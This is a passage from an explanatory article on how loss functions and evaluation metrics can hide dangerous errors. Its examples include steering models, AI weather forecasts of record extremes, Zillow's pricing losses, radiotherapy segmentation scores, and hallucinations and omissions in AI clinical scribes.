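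Engineers can check a model that predicts the 90th percentile by counting how often the true value was lower than the prediction, which should be about 90 per cent of the time. They should check this separately for different conditions, because the true value could be lower 90 per cent of the time overall but only 50 per cent of the time on the days with the most surgery, when a shortage is most likely.

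The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error. That is doubtful for blood, because a shortage of one unit may be manageable while a shortage of five could be fatal. The formula is also hard to use when underestimating is far more harmful than overestimating. If it is 999 times as harmful, the model should return the 99.9th percentile, but only about one in 1,000 past cases would lie above that value, which is too few to estimate it reliably. Even a perfect model's 90th percentile is too low one time in ten, so a system that cannot tolerate any underestimate needs some other protection.

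### The mean of two safe paths

Training on squared error produces the mean because, for any forecast q, the average squared error is

variance of the true values + (mean − q)²

No forecast can reduce the variance, so the best choice is to set q to the mean, which makes the second term zero. The mean is usually a sensible forecast when the true values cluster around one number, but if they fall into separate groups, it may lie between the groups, where no true value ever occurs.

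Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of human drivers. An obstacle stands in the middle of a wide lane. Half of the drivers pass with the centre of the car 1.5 metres to its left, and the other half with the centre 1.5 metres to its right.

| Model's path | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres left | 4.5 | 1.5 | Passes safely |
| Straight ahead | 2.25 | 1.5 | Hits the obstacle |
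| 1.5 metres right | 4.5 | 1.5 | Passes safely |

The path that hits the obstacle has half the squared error of either safe path. Switching to absolute error does not solve the problem, because all three paths then have the same error. If 60 per cent of the drivers had passed on the left, the left path would have the lowest absolute error, but the path with the lowest squared error would still hit the obstacle, only 0.3 metres to the left of its centre.

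The danger is greatest when nothing in the input explains the drivers' choices. If they passed on the right only when there was oncoming traffic, and the input shows that traffic, the model can learn when to steer to each side. The steering model makes this error on ordinary inputs that no attacker has altered.

Harm here does not rise steadily with distance from the true path, so predicting a quantile is not a reliable remedy. A path 0.3 metres from a safe one may still be safe, while one 1.5 metres away hits the obstacle and one 3 metres away is safe again. A better design returns several possible paths, or a probability for each, and lets a planner pick one after checking it for collisions. Alpamayo-R1, the driving model that produces six paths in tests, can represent paths on both sides of the obstacle.

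### Record-breaking weather

Many AI weather models are trained on squared error, so they offer a large-scale test of how averaging affects predictions. Several studies published in 2026 examine how well these models forecast extremes. A model that is accurate on most days is good enough for somebody deciding whether to take a jacket, but if it underestimates a record heatwave, a weather service may issue its warning too late or not at all.

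Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined records as values beyond anything seen at the same place in the same month from 1979 to 2017, and counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020.

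Across all temperatures that year, GraphCast and Fuxi had a lower RMSE than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). For record-breaking temperatures alone, HRES did better than all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models generally underestimated temperatures during heat records and overestimated them during cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the record.

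Zhang and colleagues mainly blame extrapolation. The models were trained on past weather that included no values that extreme, whereas HRES uses physical equations that still apply. The researchers also mention that models trained to predict the mean tend to smooth out sharp features such as wind peaks.

Probabilistic AI models, which return a range of possible outcomes instead of one mean, should do better on record-breaking events if the cause is averaging. If the cause is a lack of extreme examples, they should struggle too, as Zhang and colleagues thought likely.

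Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared both models with the European centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts that shows a range of possible weather, and with a statistically corrected version of that ensemble.

| Forecast | Heat records above every forecast in the set | Observed records per record forecast, three days ahead |
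|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Corrected ensemble | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

In the last column, 1 is ideal. Higher values mean too few forecasts of records, and lower values mean too many. The corrected ensemble misses few records but predicts too many, while both AI models predict close to the right number.

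The physics-based forecasts provide further evidence that averaging weakens extremes, even when no machine learning is involved. On record-breaking days, HRES, a single physics-based run, was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time and had a much lower RMSE. Comparing HRES with an AI model that predicts the mean is therefore partly a comparison between a single possible outcome and an average.

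The results also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. The two AI models no longer had a consistent lead when measured against ERA5, another widely used reconstruction of past weather. They led again when Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 weather stations. Even then, 50 to 52 per cent of station records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. The study covers one year and one variable, so it does not show how these models handle extreme rain or wind.

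Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking also depends on the measure. Zhang also led the study that favoured HRES. The group compared HRES with three AI models that each return a single forecast. The following numbers, based on the group's percentages, are for every 100 heat records in 2022, over lead times from one to ten days.

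| Model | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison measures errors only on days when a record occurred, so it excludes false alarms, and HRES generally scores best. Another measure also counts false alarms, but penalises them three times as heavily as misses when the errors are symmetrical around the record. By that measure, the AI models generally do better at longer lead times.

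A weather service should instead weigh the errors by their consequences. On these figures, Aurora's errors cause less total harm than HRES's if a missed heat record is up to about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is worse than that, as it may well be when people could die, HRES is better.

Biegert and colleagues also found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, and that most of the difference between their scores came from poor calibration. A weather service could therefore reduce an AI model's misses by issuing warnings at a lower forecast temperature. But Zhang and colleagues had tested many such adjustments, and HRES still gave fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both found the same share of records.

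The studies support averaging as a substantial part of the explanation, but they don't rule out an extrapolation problem. Retraining the same model with only its loss changed would have separated the two causes more cleanly, but Wessel and colleagues did not do this. The earlier result also may not apply to newer systems. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the earlier study, as saying that the earlier study's three AI models belonged to an "older generation".

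### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, a US property website, publishes the Zestimate, a computer-generated estimate of what a home is worth. When someone looks up a home out of curiosity, an estimate that is 5 per cent too high does little harm. A person who is thinking of selling can compare it with recent sales or ask an estate agent. In 2018, Zillow also began to buy, renovate and resell homes through Zillow Offers. An estimate that was too high could then make the company overpay for a home.

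A company can also overpay on average when its estimates are unbiased, if owners accept high offers more often than low ones. Suppose half of its offers are 5 per cent too high and half are 5 per cent too low. If 80 per cent of owners accept the high offers and 20 per cent accept the low ones, the company overpays by an average of 3 per cent on the homes it buys, or $9,000 on a home worth $300,000. It is unclear how much this effect contributed to Zillow's losses.

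The company also had to predict future prices, whereas a displayed estimate concerns a home's value today. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the business depended on accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). A Zillow spokesperson told CNN Business that the company had used the Zestimate only as "a starting point" for its offers and that forecasting future prices was the hard part. The losses therefore do not show that the Zestimate was a poor guide to current values.

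Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), and had lost about $304 million because it paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It also planned to cut a quarter of its workforce. The Real Deal (2022) reported an average loss of about $25,000 on each home sold, before interest. Zillow warned in its *10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, that closing the business could disrupt the sale of the remaining homes. The model's errors did serious financial harm to the company and its staff but put nobody in physical danger.

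Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Two weeks earlier, however, Zillow had paused its purchases and cited a shortage of workers and builders to renovate the homes, according to another Fortune report (2021). The two explanations are compatible, because slower renovations delay sales and force the company to forecast prices further ahead. The pandemic made forecasting harder because it briefly froze the housing market and then contributed to an unprecedented rise in prices, so past sales were a poor guide to future prices.

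Zillow's decisions mattered as well as its forecasts. Bisnow reported that its rivals Opendoor and Offerpad had begun to buy fewer homes that summer because they were wary of how hard prices were to predict. Zillow could have done the same, or based its offers on a lower quantile of the expected resale price. Fewer owners would have accepted the lower offers, but Zillow would have overpaid less often.

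## Segmentation: where the wrong pixels lie

A mask is the set of pixels in an image, or voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in a medical scan, that a segmentation model gives the same label. Radiotherapy planners use masks to aim radiation at a tumour and keep it away from healthy organs. Doctors use them to check whether a tumour has grown, and a car's planning software uses them to determine where the car may drive.

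The same error can matter in one use and be harmless in another. Suppose a mask leaves out a strip along one side of a tumour and includes an equal volume of healthy tissue on the other side. The measured volume is right, but radiation aimed at the mask could miss part of the tumour. A mask that is slightly too small all the way round may be good enough for aiming, because planners usually add a margin around the outline, but it can hide growth when used to measure the tumour. If a tumour has grown from 10,000 voxels to 10,500 and the new mask is 5 per cent too small, the mask contains only 9,975 voxels.

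### Overlap and boundary distance

The usual measure for medical masks is the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes:

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

P is the predicted mask and T is the true one. A perfect mask scores 1, and a mask with no overlap scores 0. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank masks of the same scan in the same order.

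Dice depends on how many voxels are wrong, regardless of where they are. Boundary measures use the distance between the predicted and reference outlines. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray voxel can determine it, so many evaluators use HD95, which replaces the largest distance with the 95th percentile. Surface Dice is the share of points on both outlines that lie within a chosen tolerance of the other outline. *Segment Anything Pancreas* (2026), which tests a model for planning pancreatic cancer treatment, uses tolerances of 3 and 5 millimetres but warns that these are not limits of clinical acceptability.

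Masks with similar overlap can have very different boundaries. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), a new model had a Dice overlap score of 0.935 on one chest structure, against 0.912 for nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation model. But nnU-Net's HD95, the 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and reference boundaries, was nearly five times as large.

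### A missed lesion with the higher score

Suppose a patient has two tumours, one of 9,700 voxels and one of 300. Mask A covers the large tumour exactly and omits the small one. It shares 9,700 voxels with the true mask, so its Dice score is 19,400/19,700, or 0.985. Mask B covers 95 per cent of each tumour and nothing else. It shares 9,500 voxels with the true mask, so its Dice score is 19,000/19,500, or 0.974. A team that chose by Dice score would pick mask A and leave the small tumour untreated.

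The table adds other measures, calculated by assuming that the lesions are spheres with centres 50 millimetres apart and that each voxel is a 1-millimetre cube.

| Measure | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| Dice over all voxels | 0.985 | 0.974 |
| Average of the two lesions' Dice scores | 0.50 | 0.974 |
| Lesions found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Hausdorff distance | About 41 mm | About 1 mm |
| Surface Dice at 3 mm | 0.95 | 1.00 |

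Mask B scores better on every measure except overall Dice. It omits a layer averaging about 0.2 millimetres thick around the large lesion, which the planner's margin would easily cover, but no ordinary margin would reach a lesion several centimetres away. If mask B had instead lost all 500 voxels from one side of the large lesion, its Dice score would still be 0.974, but the outline would stop 3.6 millimetres short on that side.

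HD95 can hide the missed lesion, depending on how evaluators calculate it. *Segment Anything Pancreas* takes the 95th percentile of the distances from the true outline to the predicted one, does the same in the opposite direction, and keeps the larger value. The small lesion has about 9 per cent of the true surface, so mask A's HD95 is more than 30 millimetres. If evaluators instead pool both sets of distances, the small lesion accounts for less than 5 per cent of them, and mask A's HD95 is zero.

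A doctor normally checks the outlines before treatment, but the error in mask A would be hard to catch because the mask neatly outlines an obvious tumour. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review, warns that doctors may accept automatic outlines too readily because they look complete and plausible. To find the error, the doctor would have to search the rest of the scan.

### How to choose a measure

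In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend describing the problem before choosing a measure. Users record, for example, whether the boundary, volume or centre of a structure matters, how small the structures are, and how reliable the reference outlines are. A decision tree then maps these properties to a set of measures.

Evaluators should check early whether the problem is really detection. For the two-lesion patient it partly is, so they should count lesions as well as voxels, just as they would count pedestrians in a road scene.

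Maier-Hein and colleagues also advise scoring each image and then combining the scores, rather than pooling the pixels of a whole dataset, because pixels from the same image are not independent. If the two lesions belonged to different patients, pooling the voxels would still give mask A a score of 0.985, even though one patient's score would be 0.

They recommend an overlap measure by default, except when the structures are consistently small and the reference outlines may be inaccurate. For the same two lesions, an outline drawn 1 millimetre too far in all the way round scores 0.88 on the large one and 0.61 on the small one. Two careful doctors could easily differ by a millimetre, so a low score on a small lesion may be weak evidence of how good the model is.

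When misses and false alarms are not equally bad, Maier-Hein and colleagues prefer the Fβ score, a version of Dice that can give more weight to either. It would not help with the two masks here, because both only leave out voxels. Mask A misses 300 and mask B misses 500, so mask A scores higher whatever the weight.

They generally advise adding a boundary measure to the overlap measure, because overlap does not reflect shape and works poorly when structures are small or vary greatly in size. They suggest surface Dice when the reference outlines are imprecise, because its tolerance can allow for small disagreements between annotators.

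These recommendations come from 73 experts, and each part of the decision tree needed more than 75 per cent agreement. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to prove that one set of measures is better than another. The advice therefore rests on expert consensus and worked cases, not on evidence that patients do better when evaluators follow it.

### An obstacle labelled as road

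Suppose a box has fallen from a lorry and lies 50 metres ahead of a car. It is 60 centimetres wide and 30 high, and covers 24 by 12 pixels of the camera picture. The model labels all 288 pixels as road, so a planner that relies on this mask may steer the car into the box. The picture has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 2.07 million, so the error lowers pixel accuracy by only 0.014 percentage points. If the road covers 600,000 pixels, the error lowers the road's intersection over union (IoU) from 1 to 0.9995.

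Drawing the road's left and right edges one pixel too far in along 500 rows would make 1,000 pixels wrong, more than three times as many. The car would have slightly less room on each side but would probably drive no differently. If the edges were one pixel too far out, the same number of pixels would be wrong, but the planner could steer slightly too close to the kerb. Engineers should therefore count how many obstacles the mask labels as road, and report edge errors by direction. They should report those errors in metres because ten pixels span 25 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres but 5 centimetres at 10 metres.

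Video-call software uses the same kind of mask to decide which pixels to blur. If the mask cuts 10 pixels into somebody's shoulder, the shoulder has a fuzzy edge. If the software labels a cup in the speaker's hand as background, the cup disappears into the blur. Both errors are cosmetic, so developers can reasonably choose a model by average overlap and by how steady the edges look. The most serious error is probably labeling a whiteboard behind the speaker as part of the person, which leaves the whiteboard readable and compromises privacy.

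### Whether overlap predicts radiation dose

In radiotherapy, researchers can check how a wrong outline affects the dose, measured in gray (Gy), and the effect depends on where the error lies. Suppose the dose falls by 2 Gy per millimetre at the edge of the treated area. A 3-millimetre error in the outline there can change the estimated dose at the organ's edge by 6 Gy, while the same error in an area of uniform dose changes nothing. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy*, a review, makes the same point about errors near steep changes in dose, even though such errors may hardly affect an organ's Dice score.

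*Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring of organs* (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and AI-assisted outlines of 12 healthy organs in 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Eleven dosimetrists, the specialists who prepare treatment plans, drew the organs by hand. A commercial AI tool, ARTplan, also outlined the organs, and ten people then corrected its outlines. The researchers compared all the outlines with a reviewed reference set. A full course of treatment was typically 66 to 68 Gy. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation.

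| Outlines | Average Dice | Left parotid: Hausdorff distance | Left parotid: error in mean dose | Brainstem: error in maximum dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.85 | 12.0 mm | 0.23 ± 2.10 Gy | 2.45 ± 3.89 Gy |
| AI, corrected | 0.86 | 12.3 mm | −0.56 ± 1.47 Gy | 2.71 ± 2.76 Gy |
| AI alone | 0.81 | 14.6 mm | −0.48 ± 1.66 Gy | 2.99 ± 3.12 Gy |

Outlines of the parotid, a salivary gland, were more than a centimetre off at their worst point, yet the gland's mean dose hardly changed on average. Søbstad and colleagues think the error came from a small lobe at the front of the gland, which contributes little to the mean. Clinicians judge the brainstem by its maximum dose, which can rise by several gray when the outline extends slightly towards the tumour. How much a boundary error matters can therefore depend on which dose limit applies to the organ.

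The AI outlines were about as good as the manual ones by these dose measures, and reviewing them took a median of 17 minutes per patient, compared with 55 for drawing outlines by hand. The manual outlines also had errors, and two of the 2,629 were in entirely the wrong place. But the researchers optimised each treatment plan for the reference outlines, then measured how the dose appeared to change when the same plan was assessed with a different outline. They did not test what would happen if the plan were made using the AI's outlines.

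*Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy* tested this with 25 patients. The researchers re-optimised each plan using automatic outlines of the healthy organs, then measured the dose to the organs as doctors had drawn them. The dose to the target area differed by less than 1 Gy on average, and differences for healthy organs were mostly negligible, with one non-critical outlier in the spinal cord. This is better evidence that the automatic organ outlines were safe to plan with, but the researchers did not change the target outlines, so the study could not show the harm from a missed tumour.

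Small average differences can still push a dose over a limit. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* compared manual and automatic outlines of 29 organs. For 88.1 per cent of the structures, dose and volume differed by no more than 5 per cent. Of the violations of organ dose limits, 73.7 per cent appeared with both kinds of outline, 24.6 per cent only with the automatic ones and 1.7 per cent only with the manual ones. If the manual outlines were correct, a quarter of the violations that appeared with automatic outlines were false alarms, and the automatic outlines missed about 2 per cent of the real ones. A false alarm could also do harm if the planner reduced the dose to a tumour beside the organ in response.

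Several comparisons found little connection between overlap and dose error, which is consistent with these results. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* reports that an analysis of the models in HaN-Seg, a contest for outlining head and neck organs, found no clear correlation between geometric accuracy and whether doses met their limits. The salivary gland review describes a study of 20 patients with nasopharyngeal or rectal cancer in which geometric measures had little or no correlation with dose differences for most organs. However, that study found few significant dose differences, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

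*Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.18 between Dice or HD95 and measures of the dose received by different volumes of tissue. This is weaker evidence, because the models in that contest generated scans instead of outlining organs. The dose-volume measures also did not correlate with other measures of dose, so Dice may not be the reason the correlations were low.

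A very low Dice score can still be a useful warning. *Clinical Validation and Prospective Deployment of an Automated Deep Learning-Based Coronary Segmentation* (2025) tested automatic outlines of the heart and its parts. The whole heart had the highest Dice score, 0.95, and the left main coronary artery had the lowest, 0.40. The artery was also the only structure whose dose distribution differed significantly, although 45 per cent of individual cases showed no significant difference. Together, the studies suggest that Dice can identify some bad outlines but is a poor guide to which of several good ones will give the most accurate dose.

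Dice is also a poor predictor of how long an outline will take to correct. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* cites a study of 20 lung cancer patients in which Dice had a correlation of only −0.32 with the time clinicians spent on corrections. Added path length, the length of outline they had to redraw, had a correlation of 0.87 with that time.

### Few dose studies of tumour outlines

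Most of this evidence concerns healthy organs, although a missed tumour is the more direct danger. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* reviewed 40 studies and found that eight measured dose, but only one of those measured it for the target area. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that outline the target area using prompts such as clinical text. All 13 reported Dice and 12 reported HD95, but none measured dose.

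*External evaluation of a deep learning-based algorithm for automated lung tumor* gives some idea of what this leaves out. It compared reference outlines with those produced by PACS, a deep-learning algorithm, and by rigid registration, which moves an existing outline onto a new scan without changing its shape. In the table, D98% is the dose that at least 98 per cent of the outlined volume receives.

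| Outline | Average volume | D98% |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 11.62 cm³ | 53.6 Gy |
| Rigid registration | 11.42 cm³ | 47.5 Gy |
| PACS | 11.35 cm³ | 50.7 Gy |

Rigid registration was closer than the other method to the reference volume but further from the reference dose. Both methods' doses differed significantly from the reference, although their volumes did not, probably because the outlines were partly in the wrong place. If an outline of the right size extends into tissue with a lower dose, it must also leave out some of the tumour. A doctor measuring the tumour's growth might accept either outline, but a planner who used one as the target could treat the wrong tissue.

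### When a mask error becomes a distance error

A robot that prunes trees must identify which pixels belong to a tree and estimate how far away the tree is. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, trained 64 versions of a network that does both. The versions differed only in the encoder, the part that turns a picture into features for the rest of the network. The study used 2,400 pairs of computer-generated forest scenes.

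Trees fill most of each picture, so a model can score well by labelling everything "tree". In the test, 25 of the 64 models labelled almost everything that way. Their IoU for trees stayed near 0.93, but their background IoU and boundary F1 were close to zero. Boundary F1 measures how well the predicted and true edges match to within 2 pixels. The table compares two encoders that had almost the same distance scores.

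| Measure | DenseNet-121 | MaxViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| IoU for trees | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| IoU for background | 0.367 | 0.046 |
| Boundary F1 | 0.489 | 0.003 |
| Tree pixels with a distance within a factor of 1.25 of the truth | 61.0% | 61.5% |

A builder would have little reason to prefer either based on tree IoU and distance scores alone. But Lin and colleagues calculated the main distance scores on the true tree pixels, which a working robot doesn't have. The robot would read distances inside the predicted mask, including any background that the model has labelled "tree".

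Suppose a twig is 1.5 metres away and the trunk behind it is 6 metres away. The twig's mask also fills the gap beside it, so half of the mask's pixels show the trunk. If the robot averages the distances, it reaches for a point 3.75 metres away, where there is nothing to cut, even though every distance it read was correct. If the mask leaves out the twig, the robot has no distance for the twig and may push its arm into it.

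Lin and colleagues note that mask errors carry over into the distances a robot would use, but give no figures for the effect. They tested on only five scenes and trained each model once, without the pretraining that often helps larger encoders, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. The collapse of 25 models is too large an effect to dismiss as chance, though pretrained models might collapse less often. Anyone building such a robot should test distances inside the predicted mask as well as the true one, because a test on the true mask alone leaves out segmentation errors.

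## Generation: invented and missing content

Evaluators can't compare a doctor's letter with a reference letter word by word, the way they compare a mask with a reference mask pixel by pixel, because two good letters about the same patient may have few sentences in common. A false sentence can also read as well as the true ones around it.

### Many acceptable answers

A language model generates text by predicting likely words. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, point out that the likeliest text is not always the most accurate, and that a request usually has more than one satisfactory answer. This makes automatic scoring difficult. One common score, a version of ROUGE, is twice the number of words that the generated text shares with an expert's text, divided by the total number of words in both. This is the Dice score applied to words instead of voxels.

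| Generated sentence | Shared words | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient has no known allergy to penicillin" | 6 | 0.86 | No |
| "Avoid penicillin because of previous reaction" | 1 | 0.15 | Yes |

The sentence that could kill the patient scores more than five times as high as the safe one.

Human judges understand the difference, but they don't always agree. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians rated the safety of health advice, some of it written with the help of a language model. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.44 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

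Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be harmful or benign. Whether an error is plausible depends on the reader. A wrong diagnosis in a summary may convince every doctor except the one who knows the patient well. A model that makes fewer harmful errors could therefore do more harm if those errors are harder to spot. Suppose an old system makes 10 harmful errors per 1,000 notes and doctors catch 9 of them, while a new one makes 5 and doctors catch 3. With the new system, two errors reach patients instead of one.

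Invented content is often welcome in an advertisement or a party invitation. If a model adds "an evening under the lanterns" when nobody mentioned lanterns, the host can delete the phrase or provide lanterns. If it leaves out the address, the guests will ask. But the invitation could seriously harm a guest with a nut allergy if it stated, without any basis, that the cake contained no nuts.

### Four errors in one clinical note

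An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Suppose a 58-year-old man sees his doctor about a cough, and the scribe makes four errors.

| Error | What happened | What the note contains | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The doctor did not examine his chest | "Chest clear on examination" | The next doctor sees no need to examine it |
| Omission | He said his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs | Nothing about this | Nobody investigates his heart |
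| Contradiction | He said he was allergic to penicillin | "No known drug allergies" | A doctor prescribes penicillin |
| Wrong attribution | He said his father had had a stroke | "Previous stroke" | He gets treatment he doesn't need |

Real AI scribes have made similar errors. *Beyond human ears*, a review of their risks, lists records of examinations that never took place. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned a patient's account of earlier cancer care into the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft cardiology note.

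The same cardiology clinic found the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". Although this error looks worse than the name of another real drug, it is probably safer, because no doctor would believe it and it would be much harder to overlook.

Many studies count fabrications, contradictions and wrong attributions as "hallucinations", and some also include omissions. This is one reason reported rates vary so much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent.

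### Why omissions are hard to notice

A reader can question any sentence in the note. The man's doctor may see "Chest clear on examination" and remember not having examined him. But if the note leaves out the tightness in his chest, it looks the same as one for a patient who never had the symptom. Software that removes unsupported sentences can't restore the missing symptom.

As with a missed pedestrian, finding a missing symptom takes a second source. A recording or transcript can reveal it, but somebody has to go through it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), the transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes 29, so a doctor checking for omissions would have to read a transcript with nearly four times as many sentences as the note. A doctor who sees the patient a year later may have only the note, without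 the transcript needed to find the omission.

The length of a note doesn't show whether it is missing something important, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, points out that deciding what a record can safely omit takes judgement.

Sometimes the missing information never reaches the model. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made mistakes. Of nine things the interpreter left out, such as a patient's remark about not hearing well, six were also missing from one scribe's notes and seven from the other's. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a note can pass a check against the interpreter's English and still lack something the patient said.

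### Errors in 450 clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the workflow. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note sentence for support in the transcript, and each transcript sentence for relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

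| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was much more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were about nine times as numerous, so the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The gap may be somewhat smaller, since several omitted sentences can concern the same symptom. On the other hand, the 3.45 per cent omission rate makes omissions look rarer than they were, because it is a share of all transcript sentences, including any greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

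Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. The negations worried the researchers most. They appeared mostly in the treatment plan, where a colleague who had not attended the consultation could not tell which version was true.

Changing the model's instructions greatly affected its error counts. One rewrite reduced the major hallucinations in 25 notes from 4 to 1 and the major omissions from 24 to 10. Another change, which sounds safer, had the model extract a list of facts before it wrote the note, but major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Developers who add such a step should measure both kinds of error again.

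One of the two best versions produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. This is encouraging, but a system that makes a major omission in one note in nine would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 25 notes. The team was also improving its own product and chose the best versions after many attempts, so results on new consultations could be worse.

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by doctors averaged one error and four omissions each. The GPT-4 notes in their own study averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, although the two studies may have counted errors differently.

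### AI scribes on the market

In May 2026, the auditor general of Ontario reported on 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. All 20 had some problem with accuracy when tested on two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 9 fabricated information and suggested steps that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The auditor general also found that 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation.

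Omission was again the most widespread of these errors. But two conversations can only show that a product can make an error, not how often it does. A scribe that made one mistake counts the same as one that made ten, and a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for many of the 12 failures.

Evidence from working clinics is more favourable, but it depends on what staff notice. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial with outpatients, 47 per cent of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those staff said the hallucinations were frequent. The hallucinations included drugs, allergies and blood pressure readings that had not come up in the consultation. One doctor said the notes sometimes emphasised a patient's more minor problems. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*,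 clinicians who checked random samples of their own notes found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. Both methods probably undercount omissions, because these are the errors staff are least likely to see.

Researchers who look for omissions tend to find them. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found deleted words or omissions in the output of all six. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small study, physicians and psychologists rated the notes higher for clarity and consistency than for thoroughness and accuracy. A developer who asks doctors only whether they like the notes could miss these weaknesses.

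Few studies examine how the errors might affect patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks to patient safety.

### Medical advice that leaves something out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded medical advice by the harm it could cause in *First, do NOHARM*. They started from 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect patients. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a commission. The potential harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

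Suitable advice on a simple urinary infection might be to test the urine, prescribe a standard antibiotic and tell the patient which symptoms mean they should return. An answer with only the first two recommendations has a precision of 1, because both are right, but a recall of 0.67. A reader who checks each recommendation will find nothing wrong, but the patient may not know to return if the infection spreads to the kidneys.

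The researchers tested 20 recent language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. The clinical tools did best. Always recommending no action would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Even the worst system was therefore better than no advice, which matters where patients wait a long time for a specialist.

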